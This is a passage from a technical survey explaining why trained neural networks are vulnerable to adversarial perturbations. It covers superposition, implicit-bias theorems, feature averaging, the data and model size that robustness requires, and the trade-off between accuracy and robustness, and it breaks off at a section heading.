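Training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the data just as well. Researchers have proved this for small networks and proposed two main mechanisms. One is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The other is implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Both let an attacker combine many tiny changes inside the network into a large one. There is much less evidence that either mechanism explains the fragility of large image networks.

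### How overlapping features interfere

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction. The layer's activity h is a list of m numbers. It equals the sum of the feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by an activation aᵢ that measures how strongly the feature is present. To read off feature j, the next layer measures how far h extends along vⱼ. If every direction has a length of 1, the reading is

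$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but at most m directions can be perpendicular in m dimensions. If a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. The interference is usually small if most features are absent from any one input, because most terms in the sum are then zero. The network can also subtract a small constant from each reading to suppress the remaining error.

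Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and their directions are spread as evenly as possible. Two directions typically overlap by about 0.2. If one feature has an activation of 1, the reading for an absent feature is about 0.2 instead of 0, and subtracting 0.3 hides the error. But an attacker can change the activations of all 99 other features by 0.05 each, choosing the signs so that every contribution is positive. The reading for the absent feature is now 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, as if it were fully present. With random signs, the reading would typically be about 0.1. The attacker's change has a length of about 0.5, half the length needed to switch on the feature directly.

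This is the same arithmetic as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, applied inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues see superposition as a refinement of that argument, in which linearity lets an attacker follow the gradient and the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

Some networks have more features than dimensions. An 18-layer residual network for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible word pieces from 4,096 numbers. Other fragile networks have more dimensions in the last layer than classes. A standard 50-layer residual network has 2,048 dimensions there, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. In these networks, superposition must involve features other than the classes, or the network must use only a few of its dimensions.

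### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic task in which they could compute the true label of any input. For each class, the input contains some numbers that count as evidence for it, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions (a bottleneck) and then computes a score for each class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the true label.

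In this network, the best attack follows from the weights. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_s and w_t be the directions along which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class. A change δ to the input raises the target's score relative to the original class by (w_t − w_s)·Wδ. For a given l2 length, the increase is largest when

$$\delta\propto W^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

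In the trained networks, evidence for each class enters the bottleneck along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read that class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s.

For example, suppose three classes share two dimensions, and classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps equally with the other two, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the attack changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41. The largest change is then to class 3, which seems unrelated to the attack. The attack also moves the scores 1.41 times as far as an attack of the same length in the first arrangement.

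PGD attacks closely matched the predicted direction. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0. Some of this agreement is expected, because PGD follows the gradient and the formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network. Two attacks that work without access to the gradient had similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes.

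The better evidence comes from varying the amount of superposition. When the network had one dimension per class, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. An attacker could make class B outscore class A only by putting more evidence for B than for A in the input, which also changed the true label. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the networks much easier to fool.

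| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The table suggests that low robust accuracy is not mainly due to having more classes, though more classes might make the task harder. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

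### Overlaps and transfer

If one network's internal directions are a rotated copy of another's, the two networks have the same overlaps between directions and the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues proved this for their linear networks, then tested whether similar data lead to similar arrangements. They expected features that often occur together to be arranged so that they interfere less, so strong correlations in the data should reduce the number of possible arrangements.

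They trained networks from different random starting weights on three versions of the data. When the evidence for each class was independent, the arrangements differed widely between networks, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to another. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

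This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues' attacks transferred between networks that shared no training images. Both halves of the data came from the same source, so they would have had nearly the same correlations. On this account, learning the same task is not enough for attacks to transfer, since the networks behind the 5% figure had learned the same task from the same kind of data.

### Superposition in vision transformers

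Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a bottleneck just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how much each class's direction overlapped with w_t − w_s, as in the synthetic task. They compared these overlaps with estimates of how much the attack on the pixels raised or lowered each class's score. They left out the original and target classes, which would match automatically.

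On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists fell from 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck to 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The trend was the same in a 50-layer residual network and in a network without convolution or attention. In one attack that changed an image's classification from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

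Part of this correlation would appear in any network that computes ten scores from only two numbers, because a change that favours one class over another has to move the other eight scores in a fairly predictable way. The correlation shows that attacks have the predicted structure, but not that the bottleneck makes the network easier to fool.

The robust accuracies suggest that superposition in the last layer is not the main cause of the fragility, though interference in earlier layers could still matter. As the CIFAR-10 bottleneck widened from two to ten dimensions, the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Yet robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and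 colleagues use these figures to argue that the fragility doesn't come from a general lack of capacity, because the wider bottleneck did improve accuracy on blurred and noisy images.

They also trained vision transformers without a bottleneck, using increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance in the layer's activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. The correlation measures what successful attacks look like, not how easily they succeed, so these results may not really conflict with Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers or Melamed and colleagues' proof, in which penalising large weights helped.

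Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input. They expect superposition to matter most when a network is short of capacity.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, argues that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. On this view, perturbations look like noise because they slightly change many unrelated features whose representations overlap with the target feature's. Less superposition would also explain why robust networks are easier to interpret, because a single unit could then represent a single feature.

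In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that interference makes small networks vulnerable to attack. Gorton and Lewis built on this work by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The share of features present in each input ranged from 10% to 100%. Features interfere less often when fewer are present, so networks trained on sparser inputs represent more features. Because the task has no class labels, an attack is a small change to the input that makes the reconstruction worse.

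Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip when features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions along a shared dimension. The dip may occur because activating one feature in such a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features the networks represented per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

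For real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They also had to measure it indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, drawn from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should increase the reconstruction error. Among ImageNet networks trained against l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the more robust networks had lower error.

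There is another plausible explanation for this, though they say they cannot think of one. If adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts, the layer carries less information and is easier to reconstruct. That could happen even if the overlaps between features do not cause the fragility.

They also found that PGD attacks increased the number of active dictionary features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. Interference would cause this increase, but any unfamiliar input might too, and they give no figure for random noise.

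It is also unclear which network the paper used. The paper calls it ResNet18, the 18-layer residual network, but gives its four stages widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of the 50-layer version. The 18-layer network's final stage has a width of 512, so either the name or the widths must be wrong.

### Why training favours a large margin

The theorems about implicit bias concern what happens late in training, after the network already classifies every training example correctly. They cover networks with one hidden layer,

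$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

where the sign of the output gives the label, y = 1 or y = −1. A typical loss is the sum of exp(−yᵢN(xᵢ)) over the training examples. The training method in the theorems is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Doubling all the weights in this network quadruples its output without changing any predicted label. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can therefore always lower the loss by making the weights larger. The weights grow without limit, and only their relative sizes affect the predicted labels.

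As the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest correct outputs dominate the loss. If two examples have outputs of 1 and 1.2, their losses are similar, at 0.37 and 0.30. Once those outputs have grown to 100 and 120, the first loss is nearly 500 million times the second. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest outputs, and training adjusts the relative sizes of the weights to reduce the loss on those examples.

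Lyu and Li proved in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020, where this process leads. The relative sizes of the weights approach a solution that meets the first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) of the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every } i$$

where θ is the list of all weights. In other words, training looks for the smallest weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Any best solution meets the KKT conditions, but other solutions can meet them too.

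For a linear classifier, this also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which makes the classifier robust on the training data. In a network with a hidden layer, small weights no longer necessarily maximise that distance.

### Robust networks that training does not find

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the difference with two networks that give identical answers on the training data. Each of the d training examples has d coordinates. One coordinate is √d and the rest are zero, and the nonzero position is different for each example, so the examples are perpendicular. Half are labeled 1 and half −1. Both networks have one hidden unit per example.

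In the robust network, each unit has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. The unit outputs 1 on its own example. On every other example its input is −1, so it outputs 0, and a small change to an example doesn't switch on any other unit. The attacker needs a change of at least √d/2, which is 27.7 for inputs with 3,072 values.

In the fragile network, each unit's weights are half as large, xⱼ/d, and it has no bias. It still outputs 1 on its own example and 0 on the others. But its input on the others is exactly 0, so any small change in the right direction activates it. An attacker who starts from an example labelled 1 can raise each of the d/2 units for the other label by 4/d, which together lower the network's output from 1 to −1. The change to the example has a length of only 2.83, however large d is.

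The fragile network has smaller weights, which gradient flow favors. It also has no superposition, because each unit responds to a direction perpendicular to all the others. It is fragile because it adds up the outputs of many units to reach a single yes-or-no answer. The network in Stevinson and colleagues' task instead compares the classes one by one, so perpendicular directions were enough to make it robust.

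The theorems generalise this example to nearly perpendicular training inputs of length √d. A robust network exists for these inputs, and flipping its label for any of them requires a change of length proportional to √d. But every network that meets the KKT conditions is fragile. If there are m training examples and both labels are reasonably common, a change of length on the order of √(d/m) can flip such a network's label for any example. The attacker can use the same direction for every example, adding it for one label and subtracting it for the other. This direction depends only on the training data, so the same attack works on every such network, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on the same data.

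The theorem's conditions are strict. For inputs of 3,072 values each, it covers at most about 1,000 if they are exactly perpendicular, but only about eight if they are random, because random inputs are not quite perpendicular.

Experiments suggest the effect extends further. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs with random labels, with d up to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had nearly the smallest output, and a change much shorter than √d along a single direction could flip all of those. Widening the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

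These results concern training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended them to new inputs. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and each cluster has one of two labels. They proved three things about networks with one hidden layer:

- Some network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly and resists every change shorter than √d/8.
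- A network that meets the KKT conditions also classifies nearly all new inputs correctly.
- That network is nevertheless fragile, because one direction flips nearly all new inputs with a change of order √(d/k).

The fragile direction now depends on the cluster centres instead of the particular training examples, so the theorem can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different samples of the same data. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be robust on such tight clusters, so the fragility is not an unavoidable result of the data.

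The theorem allows large training sets, but its other conditions are hard to meet for inputs as large as real images. For inputs of 3,072 values, with exactly perpendicular cluster centres 78 apart, it covers at most nine clusters if each has a radius of about 1. That limit rises to about 300 as the clusters shrink to points, and falls to zero if they are as wide as the theorem allows in principle.

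### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that when a network is trained on clustered data, every hidden unit that pushes the output towards label 1 ends up with weights close to a multiple of the average of all the cluster centres with that label. The same is true for label −1. The network therefore never learns to distinguish clusters that share a label.

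Suppose there are k = 10 clusters in d = 3,072 dimensions, five for each label, with perpendicular centres of length 55.4. A feature-averaging network compares how far an input extends along the sum of the five positive centres and along the sum of the five negative ones. An attacker who starts at a positive centre can make these equal by subtracting a tenth of every positive centre and adding a tenth of every negative one. Going any further in that direction flips the label. This change has length √(d/k), or about 17.5, whereas a classifier that assigned each input to its nearest centre would resist changes of up to 39. With 100 clusters, a change of 5.5 would be enough to defeat the averaging network, but the nearest-centre classifier would be as robust as before.

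Vardi's and Frei's teams analyzed networks in the limit of infinite training. Li, Pan and colleagues instead analyzed a finite number of gradient descent steps, starting from very small weights and keeping the output weights fixed. Their proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. In an experiment with ten clusters, the units still learned averages with only 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than k¹⁰.

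Their remedy for this kind of data is to train the network to name the cluster instead of just giving the label 1 or −1. They proved that each unit then learns a single centre, and that combining the cluster probabilities into a yes-or-no answer gives close to the best possible robustness. Finer labels alone do not guarantee this, because a fragile network can also name every cluster correctly, but in this case the implicit bias of gradient descent favours the robust solution.

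To test this on photographs, they divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one 18-layer residual network to predict the group and another to predict the class, then used both to predict the group. The network trained on the ten classes was more robust, and a similar experiment with odd and even handwritten digits gave the same result.

Training with finer labels does not solve the whole problem, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn all ten classes and are still fragile. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine many small, meaningful features into one fragile feature in more complex ways. That could happen within a class such as "dog", which covers many breeds and poses.

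### Changing the activation function, and feature purification

Whether training produces a fragile network also depends on the activation function. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) reports that training on clustered data can produce a robust network if a different activation function is used.

Vardi and colleagues' fragile network shows how this could work. Suppose each unit squared its output. The unit for the original example would still output 1, but each unit that the attacker raised by 4/d would contribute only 16/d². In 3,072 dimensions, the 1,536 raised units would together lower the output by less than 0.003 instead of by 2. Squaring makes small activations much smaller, so their total stays small. This calculation keeps the original weights, but training a network with squared outputs might produce different ones. Whether other activation functions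 help large networks has to be tested by experiment.

*Feature Purification*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, combines elements of both mechanisms. It argues that ordinary training leaves each hidden unit with weights that mostly match a useful feature but also contain a faint mixture of many others. The mixture has little effect on natural inputs, which each contain only a few features, but an attacker can alter an input to exploit the whole mixture at once. Adversarial training removes much of the mixture, which "purifies" the feature. Similarly, Gorton and Lewis saw interference fall after adversarial training, although they studied a different kind of network.

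### Where the two accounts disagree

The two mechanisms lead to different expectations about how a network's design and training affect its robustness.

| Change | Superposition | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Should help if the number of features stays the same | Should make no difference in networks with one hidden layer |
| A different optimiser | Should matter only if it changes how features overlap | Could matter, because the theorems assume gradient flow and a particular type of loss |
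| More layers | Interference can build up from layer to layer | No proof of fragility beyond one hidden layer |

Each account's prediction about width has held on its own synthetic data. Adding dimensions made Stevinson and colleagues' small networks far more robust, while adding units did not help Vardi and colleagues' networks. The vision transformers' robust accuracy hardly changed as the bottleneck widened, which fits Vardi and colleagues' result better, but that experiment widened only one layer. Stevinson and colleagues also expect larger networks to represent more features, in which case superposition would persist.

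The evidence on optimisers is indirect. Stevinson and colleagues trained their vision transformers with AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 100%. With that target, the loss does not keep falling as the weights grow, so the argument for a maximum margin does not apply. The networks were still fragile, so fragility does not depend on the exact conditions of the theorems, though a different implicit bias could have a similar effect.

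The theorem about margins covers many ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer, but the proofs that the resulting networks are fragile do not. Li, Pan and colleagues did find feature averaging in the last two layers of a deep network, after training those layers on features that an 18-layer residual network had already learned. The evidence for superposition in deep networks comes from bottlenecks that researchers added and from the indirect measure that Gorton and Lewis used. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to change how much a deep network's features overlap while keeping the data and the training method the same, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to do that.

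## What does robustness cost in data, model size and accuracy?

A robust classifier can need more training data and a much larger network than an ordinary one, and it is sometimes less accurate no matter how much data it is trained on. Each of these effects can be proved for simplified data. The theorems give no usable numbers for photographs, partly because the constants are large or unknown and partly because nobody knows how many dimensions photographs really have.

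### How many more examples does robust learning need?

Adversarial training can succeed on the training images and still fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it correctly classified nearly all of its training images but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so its robustness generalized much less well than its clean accuracy. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust accuracy reached about 90%.

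To see whether a shortage of data could cause this, they studied two classes of points with d measurements each. The classes have averages θ and −θ, and every measurement contains independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, while σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). A single measurement is then weak evidence of a point's class, but all d measurements together are enough to identify it.

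Ordinary learning needs only one example here. Multiplying that example by its label (1 or −1) gives the weights of a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. For an l-infinity budget ε of up to 1/4, robust learning needs a number of examples n that satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\le\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\le c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed budget, the number of examples therefore grows roughly as √d. Only if the budget is below about d^(−1/4)/4 is one example still enough.

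The upper limit comes from averaging the labelled examples. Noise left in the average ends up in the classifier's weights. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because their own noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights and mostly cancels out. But an attacker's effect on the score grows with the sum of the absolute weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, and the noise increases that sum.

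Suppose there are 3,072 measurements and σ² is 20. A classifier trained on one example gives a new input from the first class a score of about 3,072, give or take 1,100, so it is right more than 99% of the time. An attack with a budget of 0.25 lowers the score by about 2,800, so robust accuracy is only about 59%. Averaging four training examples reduces the attack's effect on the score to about 1,500 and the random variation to about 600, which raises robust accuracy above 99%.

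The lower limit applies to every learning method, however much computing power it uses. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is some vector z, and the remaining uncertainty about new points has the same shape for both classes. An attacker can subtract z from every point of the first class and add it to every point of the second. Given only the training data, the two classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack is allowed if no entry of z exceeds ε, which holds when n is small. Because the attack makes the same change to every point in a class and works against every classifier, the model also reproduces the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers.

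This guarantee is weak at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. In the case above, the largest entry of z after one training example would be about 0.8, more than three times the budget, so the proof does not rule out a better method that is robust after a single example. The theorem describes how the amount of data needed grows with dimension, but it does not give the number of photographs a network needs.

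The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every measurement is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each measurement to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. With that layer, even ordinary training gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a method will work on harder images.

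They also trained networks on subsets of three datasets. In all three, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. The clearest case was SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require a larger network. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) considers n random points on a sphere in d dimensions, with labels chosen by coin flips. A network with one hidden layer can fit these labels with about n/d units. The paper conjectures that a network with k units that fits them must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, about 16 units could fit the labels, but the constant would be at least about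 55. Reducing it to around 1 would take about 50,000 units, one for each point.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture in special cases, such as when there are about as many points as dimensions. When they increased d in experiments, the steepest gradient they found stayed roughly constant in networks with n units but grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d units.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with p parameters (adjustable numbers), including deep networks with residual connections. The output must change smoothly as the parameters change, and the parameters must not be enormous. Because of this last condition, the theorem does not quite settle the original conjecture. Let the labels lie between −1 and 1, and let s² be the part of their variance that the input cannot predict. With high probability,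 every function f in the model obeys

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le s^2-\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\delta}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms. The condition on the left means that the function fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, so it must have memorised some of the noise.

The theorem requires label noise because otherwise the correct rule could be simple and smooth. If the label were the average brightness of an image, a tiny network could fit any number of images with a gentle slope, and no lower bound on its size would hold.

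The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips and the function has to match them exactly. It has three steps:

- Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. Isoperimetry implies that its values on random inputs cluster within about L/√d of their average. It therefore cannot be 1 on many inputs and −1 on many others, and at least one of those values has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
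- About half the labels are 1 and half are −1, so the chance that this function fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
- A model with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably from each other. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The bound is close to the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points are far apart, so a function can place a smooth bump of the right sign on each training point and be zero elsewhere. This function has n(d + 1) parameters, and its slope does not grow with n or d.

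### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each. For a network with p = 36.5 million parameters, nd/p is about 4.2, and its square root is about 2. Lowering either to 1 would take about 154 million parameters.

Even taken at face value, a constant of 2 would not make this network fragile. The theorem scales inputs to a length of about 1, so an attacker would have to change an image by at least half its length to move the output from 1 to 0. Attacks are usually limited to an l2 change of about 1.8% of the length of a mid-grey image.

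The true bound is also much lower than 2. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of two-class labels were flipped at random, s² would be about 0.13 and δ/s at most 0.36, which lowers the bound to about 0.7. One version of Bubeck and Sellke's proof has explicit constants, which reduce the bound by at least another factor of 100 for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Any function that outputs 1 at one point of the sphere and −1 at another already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so the proven bound adds no information at this size.

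The right value of d is uncertain too. Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to apply with a smaller effective dimension if photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. Salvatore and colleagues used nearest neighbours to estimate a dimension of about 20 for CIFAR-10 images, which would lower the square root from 2 to 0.17. But the effective dimension also depends on the scale of the data. A sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r², so tightly clustered images could have a higher effective dimension than such estimates suggest.

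Bubeck and Sellke made a rough comparison between their law and real networks, which they call highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law gives an estimate of 1 million to 10 million parameters, which is closer to those results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

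For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had 100 million to 1 billion at the time, so they suggested that the lack of robust ImageNet models might simply be due to networks being too small. That conclusion depends on an effective dimension in the thousands. They also mention a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached.

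The law rules out smooth small networks but does not guarantee that large ones will be smooth. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, widening the hidden layer made almost no difference to fragility. The law also constrains only a function's steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data and still be almost flat at a typical input. Nor does the law apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and they point to experiments in which stopping early helped. It does still apply to a small network made by compressing a large trained one.

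### Dropping the isoperimetry assumption

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry, so Wu and colleagues derived bounds for any data within a ball of radius 1. The first is √(n/p), smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of √d. The second, n^(1/d), holds for networks of any size.

| Bound, without constants | Assumption about the inputs | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | CIFAR-10, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
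| √(nd/p) | Isoperimetry | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| √(n/p) | Confined to a ball | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| n^(1/d), any network size | Confined to a ball | 1.004 | 1.7 |

The first bound is nearly trivial. Fitting n noisy labels usually takes at least n parameters, so √(n/p) is at most 1, and any function that outputs both 1 and −1 is already at least that steep. Wu and colleagues infer that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. Their theorem allows this but doesn't prove it, and the stronger law rules it out for isoperimetric data. They also say that their result confirms the 2020 conjecture for networks whose weights are not too large. But the conjecture counts hidden units, each of which has about d parameters, so in terms of parameters it is stronger than their bound by a factor of √d.

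The n^(1/d) bound arises because points in a ball get closer together as their number grows, and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. A function that fits both labels has to be steep between the two points. Wu and colleagues call this a "curse of big data" and suggest that using less training data or adding extra dimensions may help.

This does not contradict Schmidt's team, who studied how well a classifier handles new inputs, because the crowding matters only for a classifier that memorises noisy labels. The effect also grows very slowly with more data. In 20 dimensions, doubling the bound takes about a million times as much data. However, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as dimensions were added.

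### From smooth fitting to robustness on new images

The law links a network's size to its slope and its fit to the training data. It does not directly concern robust accuracy on new inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between that accuracy and these quantities an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) claims to have solved it.

Mandal and colleagues start from functions with a small Lipschitz constant, whose robust error on the training data is close to their ordinary error there. A function that fits the training data below the noise level must do worse on new data, because it cannot predict new noise, so its robust error must rise too. They then show that the bound has the same order for robust error as for ordinary error, and recover the n^(1/d) rate. This extends the law to robust error, but it does not show that a smooth network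 will be robust on new images, so calling the problem solved seems too strong.

They also tested which law fits real networks better. They trained convolutional networks on 1,000 to 10,000 MNIST digits, varying the size from about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters. After limiting the outputs to the range from −1 to 1, they measured the steepest slope between any two training images. The best fit was

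$$L\propto n^{0.16}\,p^{0.03}$$

The original law suggests exponents of 0.5 and −0.5, while the n^(1/d) law suggests 0.1 and 0 if the effective dimension is 10. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the n^(1/d) law describes MNIST better.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. Both laws are lower bounds, so a network steeper than both is consistent with both. The fit explains only 31% of the variation in the logarithm of the slope. More importantly, the slopes were measured between training images, not in the directions an attacker would choose. When the network's outputs are bounded, the steepest such slope depends largely on the distance between the closest images with different labels. Among n random points in 10 dimensions, the distance between the closest pair shrinks as n^(−0.2), which alone would make the measured slope grow as n^0.2, whatever the network had learned.

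### Can robustness require lower accuracy?

In Schmidt's Gaussian model, a classifier can be both accurate and robust given enough training data. But Tsipras and colleagues described a data distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict no matter how much training data there is.

Suppose the first measurement of each input matches the label (1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 10,000 measurements each average 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Each one alone barely helps predict the label, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every measurement by 0.06 can give those 10,000 the distribution they would have in the other class. This attack can't flip the sign of the first measurement, which would take a change of more than 1.

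A classifier that uses only the first measurement is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack must be much less robust. The attack makes an input whose first measurement is right look just like an unmodified input from the other class whose first measurement is wrong. Such unmodified inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a total error of 1% can mislabel at most a fifth of them. It therefore misclassifies at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

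The conflict between accuracy and robustness arises because the attack can make inputs from one class look like inputs from the other. It disappears if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. A classifier that compares an input's distances to the two classes is then perfectly accurate, and no change to the input shorter than r alters its prediction.

CIFAR-10 images with different labels seem to be far enough apart for a network to classify them robustly. Schmidt's network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack. If a network resists every change of up to ε to two images with different labels, those images must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise some image between them would need both labels. The attack may have missed some successful changes, and the training images don't cover a whole class. Still, the result suggests that overlap between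 the classes is not the main obstacle to robustness.

### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, finding it could take too long. Bubeck and colleagues mention computational complexity as a separate way to study what robustness requires. Computing time is not a problem in the Gaussian model, because averaging examples is quick, but it can be a problem in other models.

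In a hypothetical task, each input has 1,000 measurements that are randomly 1 or −1, and the product of a secret subset of them equals the label 90% of the time. One further measurement is always 0.01 times the label. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn because the sign of that last measurement always matches the label, but an attacker can flip that sign by changing the measurement by 0.02. A robust classifier has to use the secret subset.

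A few thousand examples are enough to identify the subset, because the correct one matches about 90% of the labels and every other one matches about half. But there are 2^1000 subsets to check. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, and the time known methods need grows almost exponentially with the number of measurements. If the product always matched the label, ordinary algebra would find the subset quickly, so the 10% of mismatches make robust learning infeasible here. Nobody has shown that the robust patterns in photographs are hidden in this way.

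## How robust are the best defended networks?

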